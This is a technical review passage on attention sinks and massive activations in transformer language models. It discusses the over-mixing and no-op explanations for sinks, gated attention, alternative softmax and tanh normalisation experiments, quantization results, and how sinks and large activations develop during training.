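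These small models can have sinks without massive activations. The BOS token's hidden state became unusually large only in models with at least three layers. When those models were trained with a different optimiser, the hidden state stayed at an ordinary size but the sinks remained.

### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues consider the whole network instead of a single head. If each layer moved every token a tenth of the way towards the average of all tokens, the differences between tokens would shrink to 3% of their original size after 32 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, and to less than two millionths after 126, the depth of Llama 3.1 405B. Real models don't follow this rule, because their feed-forward blocks can restore differences. But the risk of tokens becoming too alike still grows with depth, and sinks could reduce it by keeping heads from mixing tokens.

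The team supports this with a bound on how much a small change to token i at the input can affect token j after L layers:

effect ≤ C^L × the sum over all routes of a_1 × a_2 × … × a_L

A route is a chain of tokens, one per layer, through which information can pass from i to j. Each factor a is the attention from one token to the one before it on the route, summed over all heads. When a route stays at the same token, the factor is larger by 1 because the hidden state carries over. C is a constant that depends on the weights.

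These routes end at a first-token sink, because the first token can't receive information from later tokens. In a layer with 32 heads, a token's attention weights on all tokens except the first could total nearly 32. If each head puts 97% of its weight on the first token, that total is about 1.

This is an upper limit, so it can't prove that a model without sinks would mix too much. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token can change them. Sensitivity to one token is also not quite the same as mixing. If every output were the plain average of 1,000 tokens, all outputs would be identical, but changing one token would move each output only a thousandth as far.

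Barbero's team then tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. The change spread much further through the hidden states without the BOS token. Removing the token also made the attention maps smoother and, in long sums such as "10+06+03", brought the final hidden states closer to their average.

This test is hard to interpret because Gemma 7B may simply work badly without its BOS token. The effect was severe in one of the team's own small models, which have about 120 million parameters. That model was trained with a BOS token always in first place, and removing the token lowered the sink ratio from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed BOS token used the first word as its sink, with a sink ratio of 65% and a loss of 2.70. In another, where tokens could attend only within their own document, the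 ratio was 28% and the loss was 2.67. The number of sinks can evidently vary a lot without much effect on prediction quality.

According to the over-mixing argument, models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. Of the small models, those trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost none, while those trained on longer sequences had many, at similar loss. The same argument implies that larger models should also have more sinks. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. The no-op argument can also explain the increase with model size, because the largest model has 16 times as many heads as the smallest, and more specialised heads would be idle more often.

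Sinks can't protect a model on arbitrarily long texts. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when the vocabulary is fixed, softmax attention must spread out as the number of tokens grows, because the gap between logits is limited. This also applies to attention on a sink. If the first token had a logit of 8 and all the others had 0, it would receive only 0.3% of the attention among a million tokens.

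*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink token. If so, massive activations should be unnecessary when something else stops the sink token from contributing. Consistent with this, the paper reports that after massive activations were suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. Massive activations and sinks also changed separately in the small models in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), where adding a gate reduced the largest activations from 74.9 to 36.2 with little change in the sinks.

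### One large token dominates the whole table

Earlier work had found that in the middle layers of language models, most of the variation in the hidden states lies along very few directions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single token with massive activations is enough to produce this effect.

The hidden states at one layer form a matrix X with one row x_i per token. The total energy of X is the sum of its squared entries, and the energy along a direction v of length 1 is the sum of (x_i · v)² over all tokens. The top singular direction is the v with the most energy, so the energy along any v is a lower bound on that maximum.

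Try the direction of the large token x_0. If M is that token's squared length, it contributes M. Every other token contributes its own squared length times cos²θ, where θ is its angle to x_0. Let R be the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and let α be the average of cos²θ, weighted by those squared lengths. Then

top share of energy ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R) ≥ M / (M + R)

Suppose one token has length 1,000 and 999 others have length 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99,900, so the top direction holds at least 90.9% of the energy, whichever way the other tokens point. If each of the other tokens has a cosine of 0.5 with the large one, this minimum rises to 93.2%. The paper also bounds the entropy, which measures how evenly the energy is spread over directions. Here the entropy is at most 1.34 bits, compared with nearly 10 bits for an even spread over 1,000 directions.

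But the theorem doesn't show whether the ordinary tokens have become alike. Even if the 999 smaller vectors were all at right angles to each other, the top direction would still hold 90.9% of the energy. Removing the large token from the table would then show no compression. Low entropy is therefore evidence of over-mixing or lost information only if it remains after that token is removed. Only the ratio between the vectors' lengths matters. Most models reach a high ratio by enlarging the first token, while Gemma 7B does so by shrinking the others.

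Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the link in Llama-3-8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. But in some other models, the sinks persisted after the compression was gone. This is consistent with the mathematics, because a token with huge activations guarantees compression, but a sink also depends on the queries and keys.

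### Where the two arguments differ

When an attention head gives nearly all its weight to a first token with a tiny value vector, its output is almost zero and it mixes almost no information between tokens, so both arguments describe the same behavior. Barbero's team also calls sinks approximate no-ops. The arguments differ on why this behavior is useful, and therefore on when sinks should appear.

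Sinks form in one-layer models on sequences of 16 tokens, where there is no repeated mixing to prevent, so over-mixing can't be the only reason for them. But the no-op argument doesn't readily explain why language models trained on 128-token sequences have almost no sinks, since their heads presumably also have nothing to add at times. However, training length affects not only mixing but also how often a token comes first and how much earlier text it can draw on.

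A head in which every token attends only to itself doesn't mix information between tokens, but it still changes the hidden state. Queipo-de-Llano's team found such heads in the last layers of several models, where they replace some of the sinks. Those layers therefore appear to limit mixing while still updating the hidden state.

Sun and colleagues found that multiplying a head's output by a gate removes sinks if the gate depends on the input, but not if it is fixed. This favours the no-op argument, because a small fixed gate would reduce mixing but wouldn't let the head switch on for some inputs and off for others.

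By both arguments, a head with a learned sink should not need the first token as a sink, because it can put its spare attention on the learned one. Yet *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has learned sinks. Queipo-de-Llano's team also found first-token sinks in GPT-OSS, whereas the survey by Qiu and colleagues reported no sinks on real tokens. The team suggests this is because the learned sink in GPT-OSS has no value vector, so it can absorb attention but can't add a constant to the hidden state. The model may still use the BOS token for that, as Sun and colleagues proposed for LLaMA2 in 2024.

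## Pretraining runs with one component changed

Researchers can train two language models from scratch that differ in only one component. This avoids the limits of proofs, which cover simplified models, and of edits, which disturb a model whose weights have adapted to its outliers. Training from scratch is expensive, so most teams train each version only once, and a small difference between two runs may be due to chance.

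Sun and colleagues trained about 40 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model for *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The standard version has 32 layers with 32 heads each and was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. (The paper's list of settings gives 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which would be only 10 billion.) This version reached a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. The researchers measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens with the usual threshold of 0.3, but counted sinks anywhere in the first half of the text.

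Ordinary training settings alone can change the sink ratio and the largest activation a lot. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its standard value lowered the sink ratio to 18.6%. Doubling the amount of training text raised it to 63.3% and halved the largest activation to 1,848. Removing weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, lowered the sink ratio to 33.8% and raised the largest activation to 12,275. Sinks and massive activations can therefore move in opposite directions, and a change of a few percentage points in the sink ratio means little.

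### Smaller activations with the sinks intact

The next runs changed the feed-forward blocks or the normalisation.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| older feed-forward block (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| linear feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
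| the same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

In released Llama models, massive activations come from a feed-forward block that roughly squares its input. This is an efficient way to produce extreme values, but not the only one. In models pretrained with linear feed-forward blocks or attention alone, large values still formed, but they built up over many layers and stayed below 700.

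The extra RMSNorm acts on each block's output just before the model adds it to the hidden state, an arrangement known as sandwich normalisation. Before the learned weights are applied, a normalised coordinate cannot exceed 64 in a model of this width, so it is much harder for one block to add thousands to a coordinate at once. The largest activation fell by 86%, but the attention sinks hardly changed.

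Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks can form without massive activations, but the sandwich result alone is weak evidence for this. If a token has one coordinate of 520 and the rest are around 1, RMSNorm scales the large one to 63.5, almost the maximum, and the token's key will still be nearly constant. Even a value of 92 would become 52.5. Whether these models still form sinks the same way depends on the size of their other coordinates.

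The tanh model is a better test. It uses Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, which replaces RMSNorm with

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

The formula applies to each coordinate separately, with one learned α shared across a layer and a learned γ and β for each coordinate. Like RMSNorm, it squashes extreme values, but a large coordinate cannot dominate the vector by shrinking the others. The sink ratio still rose to 61.0%, so this model must form its sinks in some other way. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* made the same replacement in a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model. Massive activations shrank there too, and attention stayed concentrated, though less so than before.

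### Head size and text length

Sinks became rare when Sun and colleagues cut each head's queries and keys from 128 dimensions to 8, keeping 32 heads per layer. The sink ratio fell to 4.1% and the largest activation to 291. Their explanation is that a short key vector leaves little room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

But the model with tiny heads also predicted text worse, with a perplexity of 11.3. The team therefore varied the head size while keeping the combined size of all heads at 4,096. With 512 heads of size 8, the sink ratio was 11.0% and the perplexity was 10.7. With 16 heads of size 256, the sink ratio was 52.1% and the perplexity was 10.1. Head size clearly affects the sink ratio, although these runs don't fully separate its effect from that of model quality. Poor predictions alone don't remove sinks, since the model with linear feed-forward blocks had the worst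 perplexity of all and still had a sink ratio of 58.9%.

In another set of runs, the team tested whether sinks help a model predict from nearby text. They restricted the training loss to certain positions, so some models were never trained to predict a token with little text before it.

| Positions that counted in training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
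| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The team interprets the drop as evidence that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction by letting a head put its weight on the first token and ignore distant text. This interpretation has a serious problem, because the sink ratio comes from texts of 64 tokens and the models in the last four rows were never trained to predict at any of those positions. Their heads may behave oddly there and still have strong sinks at position 3,000. Measuring the ratio at later positions would show whether they do.

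The result from Sun's 256-token model is also hard to reconcile with earlier results. Barbero's team found almost no sinks in models trained on 128-token sequences, but those models were nearly 60 times smaller than Sun's.

The largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470, yet the sink ratio on short texts was only 13.0%. If massive activations produced sinks in proportion to their size, the ratio should have been higher.

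### Gated attention step by step

Adding a gate to the output of each attention head removes sinks more reliably than any other change. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed gating in 2023 to remove outliers. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants in much larger models.

A gated head first computes its attention weights and adds up the value vectors as usual. Separately, the model multiplies the current token's normalised hidden state x_i by an extra learned matrix W. It passes the result through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. These numbers multiply the head's output, coordinate by coordinate (written ⊙), before the output matrix maps it back into the hidden state:

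gated output_i = σ(x_i W) ⊙ (a_i1 v_1 + … + a_ii v_i)

A head that has nothing to add at token i can now set its gate close to zero. Its attention weights must still add up to one, but where they go no longer matters, so the head doesn't need a harmless token to attend to. A version that takes less compute uses one gate value per head instead of one per coordinate.

Most of the comparisons used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives the largest activation, averaged over layers, and the average attention to the first token, which differs from the sink ratio.

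| Gate | Average gate value | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| one per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| on the value vectors instead | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| learned but fixed for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
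| one per coordinate, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Gating removes the sink only if each head can close its own gate almost completely at some tokens but not at others. A gate that stays above 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7B model, at perplexities between 10.0 and 10.2. Input-dependent gates gave a sink ratio of 4.5% and a largest activation of 202 with one gate per coordinate, and 6.4% and 186 with one per head. When all the heads had to share one gate value per token, the ratio was 31.2%. With fixed gates, it was between 41% and 44%. It was 41.1% with a gate that depended only on the token's position, and 31.1% with one that depended only on the token's original embedding, before any context. A switch that responds to context therefore replaces the sink, as the no-op argument predicts.

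Gating the attention output reduced the largest activation by 95%, even though the gate doesn't alter the feed-forward blocks that create massive activations. In a standard pre-norm model, massive activations therefore seem to develop largely because sinks are useful. But sinks don't depend on massive activations, since the tanh run had sinks without them.

### What else the gate improves

Gating lowered perplexity more than adding query heads did. The per-coordinate gate adds 201 million parameters to the mixture-of-experts model and gave a perplexity of 5.761. Using the same number of parameters for 16 more query heads gave 5.953. The per-head gate adds only 1.6 million parameters and gave 5.792.

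Losing the sinks accounts for at most part of the gain. The gate that never falls below 0.5 achieved nearly half the improvement with the sink still in place. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output, which adds almost no new parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a head's value and output matrices normally act one after the other, so together they amount to a single linear map of limited rank. Any nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more.

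Gating also allowed higher learning rates. Among 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, the standard version diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated version reached a perplexity of 7.078. The best standard run, at 0.0053, reached 7.363. In a 28-layer model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity only slightly, from 6.180 to 6.130.

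The largest difference appeared on long texts. The team trained the 1.7B models on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended their context to 128,000 by adjusting the position encoding. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the standard and gated models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens before the extension (79.5 and 79.8). At 128,000 tokens, the standard model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. The team suggests that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes, but has no theory of why. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that this evidence stops at 128,000 tokens and covers only models with full softmax attention.

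### Why a gate weakens the sink

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, analyse the gate's effect in both the forward pass and the training gradients. When many tokens attend heavily to one token, their outputs all contain a copy of its value vector, scaled by the attention weight. This creates a shared pattern in the table of outputs. If the pattern has energy a², the energy left after gating is

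a² · (s_1² g_1² + … + s_n² g_n²)

where s_i² is token i's share of the pattern and g_i, between 0 and 1, is how much of it the gate lets through at that token.

During training, the gradient that reaches the sink token's value vector is also a sum over all later tokens. Each term is the product of the attention weight, the gate and the gradient at that later token. A token that thousands of others attend to can therefore accumulate an unusually large gradient, which makes it a gradient sink. Small gate values reduce every term. In models with the Pythia-410M design, gating lowered average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%. The first token's value gradient fell from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average for other tokens, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67.

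Both formulas follow from multiplying by numbers no larger than one, so they also hold for fixed gates, but fixed gates leave most of the sink in place. A model can also offset uniform shrinking with larger output weights. The explanation therefore depends on the gate being selective. In a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, the gate kept 74% of the variation along directions closely aligned with the sink and 94.5% along weakly aligned ones. But this difference appeared only with all coordinates put on the same scale. Without that rescaling, the gate kept 4.7% and 4.4% of the energy, respectively, so it mainly shrinks the whole output.

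Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, separates two functions of a gate: letting a head output nothing, and suppressing unwanted content in individual value vectors. The experiments used models with 10 to 350 million parameters and three random seeds per version. In the standard model with 124 million parameters, the first token received 6.0% of the attention. A learned sink, which adds a trained term to the softmax denominator, reduced this share to 0.5%. With a gate computed from each value vector alone, the share was 7.1%.

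A value gate multiplies a token's value vector by the same factor regardless of which token is attending to it. To output almost nothing, a head must still attend to a token whose value vector the gate has scaled to near zero, so the sink remains. The first token's value vector no longer has to be small before gating, because the gate shrinks it. This explains the value-gate row in the mixture-of-experts table, where first-token attention stayed at 29.7% while massive activations almost vanished.

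The two functions contribute separately to prediction. The learned sink lowered the loss by 0.0185 in Wang's smallest models and by 0.0052 at 124 million parameters. Adding a value gate lowered it by a further 0.0036 and 0.0054, respectively. At 350 million parameters, the value gate accounted for about 46% of the combined reduction in loss. Results at this scale vary greatly by chance, and the learned sink lowered the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three 350-million-parameter pairs.

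### Changing the softmax instead

Miller's softmax, with an extra 1 in the denominator, turns out to be a gate as well. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the equivalence in a few lines. Let Z be the usual denominator, e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_T), and let the extra term be e^b. Then

e^(z_j) / (Z + e^b) = (e^(z_j) / Z) · Z / (Z + e^b)

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second equals σ(log Z − b), a gate between 0 and 1 that is the same for every token being read. Setting b to zero gives Miller's version, and letting each head learn b gives a learned sink. In the earlier example of 100 tokens with logits of −10, the gate equals the total weight of 0.0045. Unlike the gate in gated attention, this one has no parameters of its own apart from b. It closes only if all the logits are low, so the head's queries and keys have to determine both how attention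 is divided among the tokens and how far the gate opens.

Sigmoid attention scores each earlier token independently, so the weights need not add up to a fixed total. Gu and colleagues used it to find out which part of the softmax causes sinks. With the softmax, their small models had a sink ratio of 18.2% and a loss of 3.73. With sigmoid scores, these were 0.4% and 3.70. Dividing the sigmoid scores by their sum raised the ratio to 30.2%, with a loss of 3.74. Sinks therefore appear when the weights have to add up to a fixed total, even without the softmax's exponential function. This fits Ran-Milo's finding that ReLU attention can work without sinks.

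Clipped softmax, the other proposal from Bondarenko and colleagues, stretches the softmax output slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess. A head can then give a token a weight of exactly zero without an ever-wider gap between logits. The team reports that models with clipped softmax or gating performed about as well as standard ones and were much easier to quantize.

*Softpick* (2025) uses a rectified softmax, which gives no weight to tokens with negative scores and lets the weights sum to less than one. In a model with 340 million parameters, this reduced the kurtosis of the hidden states, a measure of how extreme the rarest values are, from 33,510 to 340. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The last layer still had values as large as in the softmax model.

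### Outliers that shrink everything else

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu and colleagues propose that sinks and outlier dimensions both serve to shrink other values. A sink's large logit increases the softmax denominator, which reduces the other tokens' weights, and a large coordinate similarly shrinks the others in RMSNorm. The outlier itself then contributes little, because sink tokens have small value vectors and outlier dimensions have tiny learned weights in RMSNorm. In one model, most of these weights were close to 1, but the weight for the outlier dimension went as low as 0.004.

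The team derives a bound for RMSNorm. Let r be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, g the largest learned weight, and εg the outlier's own weight. Then

root-mean-square size of the output ≤ g · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

A muted outlier lets the model scale a token's input up or down, where RMSNorm would otherwise give every token about the same size. With ε at 0.004, the bound is 0.44g when r is 0.9 and 0.14g when r is 0.99.

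To test this, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens in several versions.

| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| standard, hidden state clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| standard, clipped at 100 or 10 | – | diverged |
| gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
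| gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| tanh and gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
| tanh, gated attention and a gate after each tanh | 53 | 1.969 |

Clipping values at 100 during pretraining made the standard model diverge, but clipping them at 10 raised the loss of a model with gated attention by only 0.003. The clipped models' weights never adapted to larger values, so their failures can't come from the mismatch that complicates edits to a finished model. These results support the idea that extreme values serve a useful function in a standard model and that a gate can perform most of that function.

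PreAffine multiplies the hidden state by a learned vector just before RMSNorm. The model can then enlarge one dimension inside the normalisation without storing a large value in the hidden state. GatedNorm multiplies the output y of RMSNorm by a gate that a small two-layer network computes from y itself:

y′ = σ(W_up · SiLU(W_down · y)) ⊙ y

The network has a middle layer of only about 16 units. Both methods reduced the outliers and slightly improved the loss. But most of the differences in loss among the RMSNorm models are below 0.01, and Wang's three seeds varied by more than that. His models were smaller and probably noisier, but the ranking of the RMSNorm models is still uncertain. The divergence under clipping and the large losses with tanh are much clearer.

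Gated attention left a maximum activation of 2,800 here and only about 200 in Sun's 7B model. Qiu and colleagues attribute the large activations that remain to outlier dimensions, which the attention gate doesn't replace. They say they don't know why a model needs this kind of rescaling to train well.

### Accuracy with 4-bit numbers

The team then trained larger models, with about 24 billion parameters, on about 500 billion tokens and quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits. SmoothQuant is a standard step before quantization that scales down large activations and scales up the weights to compensate. The scores are averages over 11 tests.

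| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| gated attention | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| gated attention and PreAffine | 53.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| gated attention and GatedNorm | 54.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

Quantization to 4 bits with SmoothQuant lowered the GatedNorm model's score by 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 points for the model with gated attention alone and 2.8 points for the PreAffine model. GatedNorm was therefore only slightly more robust to quantization than gated attention alone. Most of its lead at 4 bits was already present at 16 bits, where it was 2.1 points ahead. About 0.8 of those 2.1 points come from a single mathematics test.

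PreAffine roughly halved the largest activation in the hidden state, from 1,960 to 988, but still lost the most accuracy of the three models when quantized. It moves the outlier into the normalization step, and the model still depends on it. A smaller maximum in the hidden state therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is easier to quantize. All three models have gated attention, so the comparison doesn't show how much the attention gate helps.

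### What it costs to replace normalisation with tanh

On one point the two sets of experiments flatly disagree. Replacing RMSNorm with tanh changed perplexity from 10.1 to 10.0 in Sun's model, but raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216 in the 2B model, which corresponds to a 29% higher perplexity. (The text of the second paper gives the gap as 0.259, which is the gap to the version with gated attention.)

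The original tests of the method agree with Sun's result. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. At every size, the loss with tanh was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm. The two papers aren't fully independent, since Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun co-wrote both.

| | Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
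|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion | 7 to 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion | 200 billion |
| Learning rate, RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 | Llama recipe |
| Learning rate, tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | same as for RMSNorm |
| Effect of tanh | perplexity 10.1 → 10.0 | loss 1.964 → 2.216 | loss 1.59 → 1.60 at 7 billion |

The learning rate is the most obvious difference. The 2B tanh model diverged at 0.001 and trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest rate the team tried. They compared it with a standard model trained at a rate almost nine times higher. Some of the gap may come from slow training rather than the missing normalisation, and training a standard model at 0.0005 would have shown how much. Sun's standard model did well at 0.0003, so the tanh version was not being compared with a model that trained at a high rate.

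Other work confirms that tanh models are sensitive to the learning rate. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) found that in a one-billion-parameter Llama model with DyT, higher learning rates made the variance of the hidden states grow sharply from layer to layer. Tanh models are also sensitive to their initial settings. Zhu's team adjusted the initial α for language models and added a learned scaling factor after the embedding. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* used the same scaling and still had to tune the initial settings, because other choices gave drastically worse results.

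The amount of training data is another possible explanation. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained a 64-million-parameter GPT-2 model on different amounts of text. DyT lowered the loss by 27.3% with a million tokens, where the standard model memorised its training text, and raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. Qiu's model had about 60 training tokens per parameter and Sun's about 14, which is consistent with DyT harming Qiu's model more. But data can't be the whole explanation, because DyT barely harmed Zhu's 7B model, which had almost 29 tokens per parameter, while Verma's penalties appeared at fewer than two.

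Verma also found that two of six small Llama-style runs with DyT never got far below their starting loss. Replacing Llama's SwiGLU feed-forward block with a GELU version prevented this collapse in all three runs where it was tested. Sun's and Zhu's Llama-style models, however, trained normally.

The 2B experiments with gates suggest that a model doesn't need outliers if another component performs the same function. Adding gated attention to the tanh model lowered its loss from 2.216 to 2.041, and gates after each tanh lowered it to 1.969, within 0.005 of the standard model's loss, with no activation above 53. The gated versions also used a learning rate of 0.002, four times that of the plain tanh model, so part of the improvement may come from the higher learning rate.

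Sun's tanh model had no gates and did not need them, but it had more sinks than the standard model, with a sink ratio of 61.0%. Qiu and colleagues list plain tanh models as having no rescaling in attention, but a sink does rescale attention, and it can survive the switch to tanh. Sun's model may have lost only the rescaling that works through RMSNorm. That rescaling may also be less necessary with tanh, which doesn't force every token to the same size, so the model can vary the size directly.

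If this is right, removing the attention sinks from a tanh model should make it worse when the model isn't also given a gate or a softmax that can give every token a weight near zero. The disagreement over whether replacing RMSNorm with tanh hurts performance can be tested more simply, by training both versions of one model over the same range of learning rates.

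## Studies of training over time and of the optimiser

Most pretraining comparisons measure each model once, at the end of training. Researchers who also measure checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can see when attention sinks and massive activations appear, how fast they grow and whether they later shrink.

### When sinks appear

Gu and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each. Attention sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and grew stronger as training continued. A lower learning rate delayed the sinks and left them weaker, even when the team trained the model for longer to compensate. Changing only the batch size made no difference.

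The team also varied the amount of training text, from 5 billion tokens down to 50 million, while keeping the number of steps fixed, so smaller collections were repeated more often. With too little text, the sinks disappeared, and the team reports that overfitting was not the reason.

The training text also affects which token becomes the sink. When Gu's team put a random token at the start of every training sequence, the sink ratio rose from 18.2% to 27.0%. The sink moved to the second token when they made the first two random, and it formed on the second or third token when they put the same fixed token in that position in every sequence. Evidently, the sink can form on another early token if that token carries no information about the text.

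Kim and colleagues compared training checkpoints of ordinary and gated models with the Pythia-410M design. Attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers of the ordinary model but stayed low throughout training in the gated one. The gate therefore prevents the sink from forming rather than removing it later.

Li measured damping in 13 checkpoints each of Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m. Damping is roughly a drop in how much a head's attention pattern could temporarily amplify a signal. In 202 of the 213 sink heads that ended up damped, the sink formed before the damping or together with it. Across all heads, damping was only halfway to its final level after 8.4 billion tokens. Damping is therefore more likely to be a result of the sinks than their cause.

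### How the largest values grow

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median during the training of nine Pythia models. None of the models had massive activations at the start. In most middle layers, the ratio rose quickly, then more slowly, and was still rising when training ended at step 143,000. In the first few and last few layers, it usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then fell.

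One formula fits both shapes:

ratio at step t = A · e^(−bx) · log(x) + K, where x = ct + d

A sets the height of the curve, K is the level it eventually approaches, b controls the decline, and c and d stretch and shift time. Fitted separately to each of 188 layers, the formula accounts for 98.4% of the variation on average. But a curve with five adjustable numbers can fit many smooth shapes, and the team has no theoretical explanation for this formula.

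The formula implies that the middle layers would also have declined if training had gone on long enough, though Pythia's checkpoints can't test this. The curve peaks where x · log(x) = 1/b, so any positive b eventually gives a peak, and all the fitted values allow one.

The team then tried to predict the five numbers from design features such as the model's width, its number of heads and the layer's position. On layers held out for testing, the best method explained 85% of the variation in K but only 5.6% of the variation in c, which most influences when the peak comes. The evidence is too weak for the paper's conclusion that designers could control massive activations by choosing the number of heads, because the design features mostly change together with size in the nine models. Unless the team held out whole models, the test layers also had close neighbours among the layers used for fitting.

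The ratio of a massive activation to the median can also rise while the activation shrinks. In a 51-million-parameter model trained by McClendon and colleagues, the ratio at layer 5 rose to about 400, but the massive activation peaked about halfway through training and then shrank more slowly than the median.

### Signs a few layers before a sink

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, study finished models rather than changes over training. They look for early signs of a sink in the layers just before it appears. They take a sink to form at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3. In some models this layer varies with the prompt.

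One study compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, before any of them had a sink. How the hidden states' variation was spread across directions helped predict which prompts would soon form a sink. For sinks that formed in the next layer, using this information raised average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, from 0.857 to 0.913. A stricter comparison found a clear signal two to three layers ahead and none at four.

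Their timing results for Qwen3 are relevant to whether massive activations cause sinks. The model formed a sink at layer 3 on 10 prompts and at layer 7 on 40, but the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, so the sink came first on the 10 prompts. Shi and colleagues had likewise found a strong sink in Qwen3-4B just before the block that creates the massive activation. However, some of the early sinks may have been temporary, and the layer where the sink formed showed almost no variation on longer prompts. With 256-token prompts, it was layer 7 in 499 out of 500 cases.

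Yang and Song also edited how the variation was spread after a layer had computed its attention. This slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

### How a sink collects gradients

The no-op argument doesn't explain why a massive activation keeps growing once it dominates the hidden state. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes that the size matters in the backward pass, the part of training that works back from the loss to compute gradients. These measure how a small change in each number would change the loss.

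Attention carries gradients backward along the same routes that it carries values forward. If the value vector v_s of token s changes, the head's output at each later token t changes in proportion to a_ts, the weight that t gives to s. The gradient at v_s is therefore

gradient at v_s = Σ a_ts G_t, summed over token s and all later tokens t

where G_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.9. If their gradients are identical, the total is 900 times as large as one of them. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the total is only about 28 times as large. A strong gradient sink thus needs heavy attention and some agreement between the later tokens' gradients.

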